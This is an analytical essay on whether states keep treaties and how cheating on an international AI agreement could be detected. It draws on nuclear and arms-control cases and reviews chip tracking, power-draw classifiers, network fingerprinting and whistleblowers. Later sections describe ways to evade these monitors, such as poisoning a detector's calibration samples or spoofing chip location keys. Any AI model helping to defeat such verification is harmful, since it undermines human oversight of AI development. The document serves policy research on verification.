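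The evidence is still fragile because it comes from only nine violators. Events that affected many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War, could also have changed both the record and individual countries' decisions. *Compliance*, a chapter of Kaplow's later book on the NPT (2022), keeps the argument and applies it to Japan, whose governments repeatedly considered nuclear weapons. A Japanese defence study of 1994–95 listed damage to the treaty among the disadvantages of building them.

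Members were less likely to seek weapons when more states had accepted full inspections. But the treaty's record influenced members only once about a quarter of them had accepted them. Before that, a clean record was not very reassuring, because violations might have gone unnoticed. Good inspections therefore deter cheating, but they also make any cheating they reveal more damaging to members' confidence.

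Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why this might lead a government to keep quiet about a violation. Publicity can help other countries put pressure on the cheater. But if the cheater will not stop, publicity can lead others to copy it. Some will feel directly threatened and want to defend themselves. Others will learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and expect less disgrace if they do it too. A government that wants to protect the treaty should therefore expose violations it can reverse, and hide those it cannot if exposing them would cause more cheating.

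Declassified documents show that American leaders reasoned in this way about nuclear weapons. They shared intelligence when they hoped to stop a programme, and concealed it when they thought the programme was irreversible and other states were likely to copy it. But if members of an agreement suspect concealment, they will stop trusting that an absence of reported violations means compliance. An international inspectorate that had to publish all its findings would remove that suspicion, but it would also have to announce violations that nobody could reverse.

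For an AI treaty, this matters most for countries other than the two leaders. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese training run, the US government could respond, but it might hide the discovery from France or India so that they did not restart their own projects. Those countries would then be keeping to their limits because a more powerful member had misled them, which is a form of unchecked power.

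### What a high rate of compliance proves

States comply with most treaties most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought this showed that states generally mean to keep their promises. They traced many violations to unclear rules, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to make changes. On this view, an AI body should help members comply, clear up misunderstandings and make members' conduct visible, and would seldom need to punish anyone.

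George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply because the treaties require so little. A deep treaty requires states to behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. This gives them more to gain from cheating (a larger T − R in the formula), so the treaty needs stronger penalties. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would survive without enforcement.

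A high compliance rate can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want to build dangerous AI and 80 do not. All 80 join a treaty banning it, along with 10 of the 20, and 5 of those 10 cheat. The treaty then has 90 members, of which 85 comply, a rate of 94%. But it has restrained at most five states. Comparing members with non-members would be even more misleading, because all ten non-members build dangerous AI and most of the difference between the groups is a selection effect.

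Jana von Stein demonstrated the problem in 2005 with an International Monetary Fund rule. Countries that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for everyday trade, and Beth Simmons had earlier found that accepting it made them more likely to comply. After von Stein adjusted for the conditions that lead countries to accept the rule, including some that researchers cannot observe directly, the promise seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that were similar in other respects and concluded that the promise did restrain governments. They and von Stein disagreed largely about method, so the answer depends heavily on how researchers adjust for selection.

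Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the same question for nuclear weapons in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's wider record of joining treaties to estimate how willing it was to make commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members after allowing for that willingness. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a bare compliance rate, though a country's attitude to treaties in general may not reflect its private interest in the bomb. South Korea, for instance, ratified the NPT while it had a secret weapons programme.

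The broadest evidence is more discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues published a review of 224 studies on whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Global Strategy Lab's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress, but those on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment and the sea did not.

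In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier explains that only about 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to combine statistically. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes than before. Enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, was the only feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Systems for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference.

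The repeated game suggests how these results and Kaplow's finding that inspections discourage violations could both be true, although they appear to conflict. Detection, q, deters only through R − P, the loss that follows discovery. If nobody responds to a violation, P equals R and detection deters no one, however good it is. NPT members that cheated risked losing nuclear supplies or military protection, so inspectors' findings had consequences. The game may also explain why trade treaties can succeed without formal penalties. Companies that lose business to cheating report it themselves, and their governments can respond with tariffs.

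The review cannot settle whether an AI treaty would work, because an average over many security treaties may hide one that succeeded, and a small number of studies could miss a real effect. It still weakens the case for relying on reporting and peer pressure, the main tools of today's AI bodies. Poirier adds that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. That favours an agreement among the few states with frontier developers, but it would leave everyone else out of the negotiations.

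### Whether voters want their country to respond in kind

A threat to retaliate deters only if the government would carry it out, and in a democracy that depends partly on voters. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) tested whether citizens support two kinds of response. A country can respond in kind, for instance by burning more coal when others do, or it can keep its own policy and punish them in another area, for instance with trade sanctions.

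Few people wanted their country's action on climate change to depend on what other countries did. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79% thought their country, or Europe as a whole, should do as much as it could even if others did less. In another survey of 16 countries, including many poorer ones, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement.

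Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from other countries greatly increasing their use of fossil fuels to greatly cutting it. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut.

The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when they burned more. Some people wanted to retaliate, but a similar number wanted to make up for the damage. 55% never changed their answer, 23% consistently followed other countries and 5% consistently did the opposite. The online sample leaned Democratic, though Republicans showed much the same pattern.

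Many people supported sanctions on polluters, and more so when the polluter had broken a treaty. Later climate research also suggests that citizens do not simply copy other countries. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Both groups cared what other countries contributed, but their support was unlikely to collapse if others failed to deliver. In *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), they found that other countries' behaviour affected opinion in both places, but only under some conditions. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports experiments in ten large emitters, where a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad only if the pledge was unconditional.

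People may think differently about security, because a country's secret AI might help it dominate its neighbours in a way that its coal would not. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to comply too.

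American polls show strong support for limits on AI. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. Both organisations favour stricter rules, and neither question mentioned China.

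Other pollsters asked directly about the rivalry with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters in an April survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI development to go as fast as possible rose by 14 points to 33% after people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, although half still wanted limits. Only 4% put a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

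Voters may picture the AI race differently from pollsters. In June 2026, 31% of American men and 41% of women told the Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced in AI, while 18% of men and 7% of women named the United States. People who think their country is already behind may think a warning about losing the lead describes the current situation.

None of these polls asked whether Americans would keep to an AI treaty after China had broken it, and the answer may depend on which danger they fear more. Voters who mainly fear losing control of AI would have reason to keep the limits and punish China with sanctions, because a second reckless project would add to the risk. Those who mainly fear Chinese domination would have reason to want American development to resume at once. A president who needed the support of both groups could find it hard to make either threat, sanctions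 or renewed development, convincing in advance.

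## What happened when one party stopped complying

A government that catches another breaking an agreement can make a graduated response or leave. A graduated response starts with a small, reversible penalty and grows only if the violation continues, so both sides can still return to the agreement. Leaving usually releases the other parties from their obligations too. Governments responded in both ways across four security agreements that have failed or lost members since 2018. In most of these cases, each side could see fairly well what the other was doing, so better detection alone would not have saved those agreements.

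### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for a power station, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran stated in the text of the deal that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

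Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The deal had a dispute procedure that could end in a partial suspension, but it covered violations, not dissatisfaction with the terms. The United States restored all its sanctions within six months. These also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European firms pulled out even though their governments still supported the deal. Iran lost most of the deal's benefits even though five of its six partners stayed in.

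Iran waited a year and then broke the limits in stages, promising to reverse each step if it could sell oil and use foreign banks again.

| Date | What Iran did | Could Iran undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched to about 4.5% | Yes, by diluting the uranium or sending it abroad |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on developing better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | The machines, yes; the knowledge, no |
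| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | Yes |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | Yes |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | Mostly |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal | Access, yes; the gap in the records, only partly |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade | The uranium, yes; the experience, no |

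Iran's steps in 2019 were a fair example of a graduated response. Their weakness was that they put pressure on European governments, which could not lift American sanctions. The payment channel the Europeans built to get around the sanctions completed only one known transaction. Iran's later steps were also reactions to the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist and to sabotage at an enrichment plant. They were more dangerous, and the one in February 2021 made Iran's subsequent nuclear activity harder to monitor. Talks on an American return to the deal failed in 2022. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

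If a party to the deal complained to the UN Security Council about Iranian violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. But this "snapback" restored every UN sanction at once, and the right to use it would expire in October 2025. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Council said that a country that had left the deal no longer could.

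Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August, with the deadline approaching, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. They offered to postpone it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. No agreement followed. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

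The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) says that by November the conflict had become a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz. That month Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran has not let them into the sites bombed in 2025, and they cannot say what has become of the enriched uranium. Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, and the IAEA has suggested returning in gradual, technical steps.

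Iran still belongs to the non-proliferation treaty, which a member can leave on three months' notice. The Russian magazine Profil reported on 23 November that Iranian members of parliament had registered bills to leave. Iran's envoy to the agency argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The envoy has an obvious interest in making that argument, which does not explain why Iran cut back inspections in 2021. But other governments will have noticed that inspected sites were bombed. An AI treaty that required states to declare their data centres would also give their enemies a list of targets.

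### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries can use satellites to count each other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data.

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, but said it would still respect the limits on warheads and launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks.

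The United States responded proportionately, withholding the same kinds of data as Russia while keeping to the limits. In June 2023, as it withdrew more information, it offered to discuss a future agreement without conditions, Madhani (2023) reported in *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*. The United States had to rely on intelligence to monitor Russian forces from a distance. It found no large-scale breach, though the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. This is about as much uncertainty as one would expect without inspectors, because the United States would still have detected a large violation but could not prove or rule out a small one.

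Both sides could still return to compliance, but New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which American officials did not confirm.

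The United States defended letting the limits lapse by pointing out that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), argued that the alternative was for the United States to be bound alone. Officials also objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and all of China's growing arsenal. These are good reasons to want a different treaty, but weaker reasons to refuse a one-year freeze, because Russia had mostly kept to the limits for three years without inspections and the United States could have withdrawn as soon as it saw a build-up.

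Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a few days after the expiry that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. No treaty requires this restraint, and either side could end it fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was still discussing a Russian increase beyond the old limits as only a possibility.

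The Pentagon has been planning new guidance that gives short-range nuclear weapons a larger role and might weaken the case for a bigger long-range force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at their Shenzhen summit on 19 November but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

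According to Vesti, Ryabkov told a newspaper in June that arrangements covering ballistic missile launches and large exercises were still in place, as were the hotlines. The two countries have warned each other of missile launches under a separate agreement since 1988, so the warnings continued after New START was suspended and after it expired.

### The intermediate-range missile treaty

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The right to inspect ended ten years later under the treaty, so by the time of the dispute each side relied on its own intelligence.

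The dispute was over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. The treaty allowed Russia to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence later said that Russia had tested the 9M729 this way to a range well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

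Russia denied the accusation and made its own, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The two sides met in the treaty's joint commission in 2016 and 2017 without result. In December 2017, the United States tried smaller penalties. It restricted trade with two Russian companies and began researching its own missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested it. Neither step changed the position of Russia, which was already deploying its missile.

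NATO's members formally backed the accusation only in December 2018, more than four years after it became public. The evidence came from secret sources, and the United States had been slow to share it. That month the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, but inspecting the tube could not confirm this. The United States gave six months' notice in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned, using a version of the launcher that Russia had complained about.

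Trump also wanted to leave because China had never joined, which no Russian concession could have changed. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty had China been a member. Russia proposed mutual inspections of the 9M729 and the American launchers only in 2020, when the treaty no longer bound either side. It also promised not to deploy such missiles first, but NATO did not believe the promise, and Russia dropped it in August 2025.

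### The landmine withdrawals

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines bans their use, production and stockpiling. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. Each borders Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

The five governments left the convention because the danger of a Russian invasion, which they had thought remote when they joined, had grown. They were not responding to a violation. Russia was not a member, so it had no duty to break, and members' duties do not depend on what non-members do. Members could see Russia's conduct, but the convention gave them no penalty to use against a non-member. It also forbids reservations, so a country could not keep the ban in general while exempting a strip of its border. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal, but the five governments judged them insufficient.

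The convention's exit terms encouraged them to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, but a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop countries from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. A government that expected to need mines in a war therefore had to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave before the war ended, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension.

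Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the Russian threat was not enough by itself to make a member leave. More than 150 other countries also remain bound, so the treaty lost members in one region but did not collapse.

### Penalties that start small

False alarms are the best argument for a graduated response. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each year of wrongly accusing a compliant state. If one accusation ended the agreement, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 35% (0.9^10). If the first accusation brought only a temporary penalty, and the agreement ended only after accusations in two consecutive years, the chance would be about 92%.

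The drawback is that a real cheater gains an extra year. The United States spent five years on protests and mild penalties over the 9M729, and Russia used the time to field it. Leading AI developers are only months apart, so a treaty could not allow a year between steps, let alone five. Each step would need a deadline of days or weeks, and the disputed training run would have to pause while inspectors investigated. A short pause does little harm to an innocent developer and removes most of what a guilty one gains from delay.

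Monitoring should be the last thing a state gives up in a dispute. When the United States and Russia cut data exchanges but kept the limits, neither could still detect small violations by the other. When Iran cut inspections while enriching further, it made its intentions and its stockpile harder to judge. The most basic safety arrangements may belong in a separate document, like the 1988 launch agreement. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could be kept outside any future treaty on limits, so that a dispute over a training run would not stop either side from reporting an escaped system.

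The penalty also has to affect the state that broke the agreement. Suppliers could suspend a violator's rented computing power first, then its chip deliveries, and restore both when it complied. That would work against a country that depends on foreign chips, but it would do little to the United States. When the United States left the Iran deal, it could punish other countries' companies for staying in, and nobody had a comparable way to punish it. The other members would need something to withhold from the strongest member, such as MacAskill's split keys or Dutch chip-making machines.

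### Terms for leaving

A notice period for withdrawal matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that already has the chips can train a model much faster than it can build a bomb. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days at full speed. The notice period would have to provide nearly all the warning, and it could do so only if inspectors stayed until its last day. The Iran deal required no notice because it was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

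The landmine convention shows that a member that feels threatened leaves early if exit is too slow. It might work better to let a threatened state suspend one limit for a fixed time, such as a limit on military uses of existing models, while it keeps the ban on larger training runs and inspectors remain. Some governments would abuse this, but inspectors would at least be there to see it.

End dates need similar care. The dispute over New START could have been resolved, but the treaty expired and its limits were lost. The approaching deadline on the UN sanctions pushed the Europeans to use their only strong penalty while they still had it. Limits could continue automatically during talks on a replacement, unless a party gave notice. Automatic continuation would fit poorly with Forethought's wish for an AGI project's powers to expire, but a treaty could continue limits on AI by default and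 still let powers over other countries lapse.

### Powerful states outside the treaty

Both missile treaties ended partly because China had never joined them, and five countries left the landmine ban partly because Russia had never joined it. In each case, members had accepted limits that did not bind a dangerous neighbour or rival.

Naval treaties between the world wars dealt with this through an escalator clause. Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, but the clause let them build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to join and would not say what it was building, so in 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause kept the members together for a while, but only by letting the limit rise to match an outsider, and war ended the arrangement a year later.

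An escalator clause was tolerable for battleships because one more large ship mainly threatened the enemy. If members of an AI treaty answered an outsider's dangerous training run with bigger runs, they would increase everyone's risk of an accident. It would be better for an AI escalator clause to release money and computing power for defence, or to tighten chip controls on the outsider. It would be safer still to start the treaty only once both the United States and China had joined, since a treaty missing one of them would face the complaint Trump made about China's missiles from the first day.

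### How much four breakdowns can prove

All four cases are here because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often agreements survive a violation. At least one agreement survived a violation in very similar circumstances. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States protested for years and said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone, but it stayed in the 1972 treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Similar patient pressure later failed to get Russia to give up the 9M729 missile. One difference may be that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States and had little use for the radar, while Putin wanted the missile.

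The cases are not independent either. Russia and the United States are involved in all of them to some degree, and the war in Ukraine contributed to both the suspension of New START and the landmine withdrawals. It is also impossible to know what would have happened if the parties had acted differently. Iran might have built up its stockpile after the limits expired even if Trump had stayed in the deal, and Russia might have rejected any terms the Americans could offer on the 9M729. The lessons about penalties and exits are therefore better treated as warnings to treaty drafters than as measured effects. Researchers who wanted to measure those effects would have to start from a list of detected violations, including those that governments quietly settled.

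## Could cheating on an AI agreement be detected?

Cheating on an AI agreement might be harder to detect than cheating on the Iran deal or the missile treaties. When those agreements broke down, each side could see fairly well what the other was doing. But a data center training a banned model looks much like one serving customers, and a small data center looks like any other building.

Detecting cheating matters for both accident risk and power concentration. States that comply only as long as others do must be able to check on each other, so limits meant to prevent an accident would not last long without good inspections. But inspectors who could see into every data centre would learn a great deal about governments, companies and private users, and critics fear that whoever employed them could use that knowledge to gain lasting power. That risk would be smaller if inspectors could detect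 cheating with less access.

### Why thorough inspections can make a state less safe

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is complying. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a state could let inspectors in to prove its honesty.

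Let t be the chance that monitoring catches a violation. The monitoring state needs t to reach some minimum, or the other side will cheat. The inspected state can accept t only up to some maximum, because inspections also expose its weaknesses, and beyond that point its rival would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if

minimum t that deters cheating ≤ maximum t that is safe to allow

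In the earlier example of a race for lasting dominance, a deal required at least a 78% chance of detecting cheating. If inspections that raised the chance above 60% would make a state's models easy to steal, the two sides could not agree. But if inspections revealed only violations, the theory predicts that rivals could reach a deal however strong the temptation to cheat.

Governments sometimes resist inspections because they fear how the findings could be used against them. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding weapons, and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, so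 the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count.

Bargaining over inspections can also narrow what an agreement covers. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The two countries settled that year for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the inspection dispute to AI.

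The conflict is severe for AI because the same chips serve hospitals, armies and spies, and a model's weights are worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and both the armed forces and the economy rely on it. It helps that the largest data centres are few and that private companies own many of them.

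### What each method detects and reveals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and checking how known ones are used. The methods differ in how much information they reveal.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who owns chips and where they are | The size of a country's computing power | Partly |
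| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Little beyond their location and size | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Records of training runs | False claims about declared work | Code and data, unless encryption protects them | Not at frontier scale |
| Devices beside chips | Undeclared work on known chips | The type of work, or traffic between machines | In small laboratory tests |
| Features inside chips | How much computing a chip does, and for what | Potentially everything the chip does | Not securely enough for rivals |
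| On-site inspectors | How many chips there are and whether they are on | The site's layout and security | Yes, but they cannot see what software is doing |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Whatever they choose to disclose | Yes, but unreliably |

### Finding the chips

New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the most advanced chip-making machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip and follow it to a data centre.

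Existing chips are the harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Better research could probably identify most of the other owners, but might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

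A chip's reply to a signal from a nearby server could help prove where the chip is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within five thousandths of a second would put the chip within 750 kilometres of the server. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. They note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

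Satellite images reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

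Power records can reveal large data centres more easily than small ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But a site with 100 chips is hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity.

### Checking what known chips are doing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. One approach is for the developer to keep records of everything its chips did. Inspectors would rerun random samples to check the records, then add up the chips' working time to see whether any was unaccounted for.

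Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's computation to rule out a secret training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations a year at full speed. If inspectors could account for 95% of that, the other 5% would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, they would have to account for all but 0.03%.

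Rerunning work also means showing someone the code and data. Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid this, because they use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Lawfare suggests that such methods could let the United States and China check each other without giving up secrets, which would remove much of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Recent reviews judge these proofs impractical for the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute that, but accept that enforcement today relies on developers' reports about themselves.

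Measuring electricity reveals less, and researchers tested it three times in 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power used by a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen before. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips report about themselves, and included 59 training jobs disguised as something else. Both methods caught most disguises but did much worse against some that the classifiers had not learned to recognise, with the detection rate falling to 43% in one case.

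The latest test, published on 24 November, is described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson taught a program what permitted work looked like and had it flag everything else, rather than teaching it to recognise every disguise. Using a probe on one H200's power supply, the program caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

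An operator could still defeat this check by cheating while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Kimpson found that adding just 90 seconds of training to the samples used to set the alarm level could completely hide one kind of disguised run, and no alarm went off. Inspectors would therefore need firm control of the chips during the recording. Kimpson also did not test whether an operator could beat the detector by studying it and adjusting the disguise.

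False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large banned run would set off thousands of chips together, but a test on one chip cannot show whether this filtering would work.

Inspectors could instead rely on network taps on a data centre's cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later demand randomly chosen pieces and check them against the fingerprints, which would no longer match if the data had been altered. If 1% of the pieces came from undeclared work, checking 300 of them would give inspectors about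 a 95% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The method suits rivals because neither has to trust a processor made by the other. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* considers the need for such trust a likely deal-breaker. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for rerunning declared work.

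Chips could also monitor themselves. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help fix faults, and a government could probably tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could tell that someone had tampered with them.

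### Inspectors, whistleblowers and the weakest check

A switched-off chip is the easiest thing for an inspector to verify. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check another way. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows ordinary use but forbids large training runs. It is also far more disruptive, because hospitals and businesses would lose their AI too.

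Detection through whistleblowers requires no new technology, and they might report a hidden site that no monitoring device could reach. Article X of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would offer them and their families asylum. Exposure is more likely when more people know the secret. If each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 500 staff would have a 92% chance of being exposed that year, compared with about 10% for a project with 20 staff. To prevent leaks, a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives. As AI takes over more research, secret projects may also need fewer people.

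*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent layers of checks. Three independent checks that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would together have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6^3), just enough in the dominance example. But a cheater will look for the route with the weakest checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a banned run in a declared data centre and a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheater would build a hidden one and face only a 40% risk of being caught. Better devices on known chips cannot raise that figure.

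### How quickly a violator could finish

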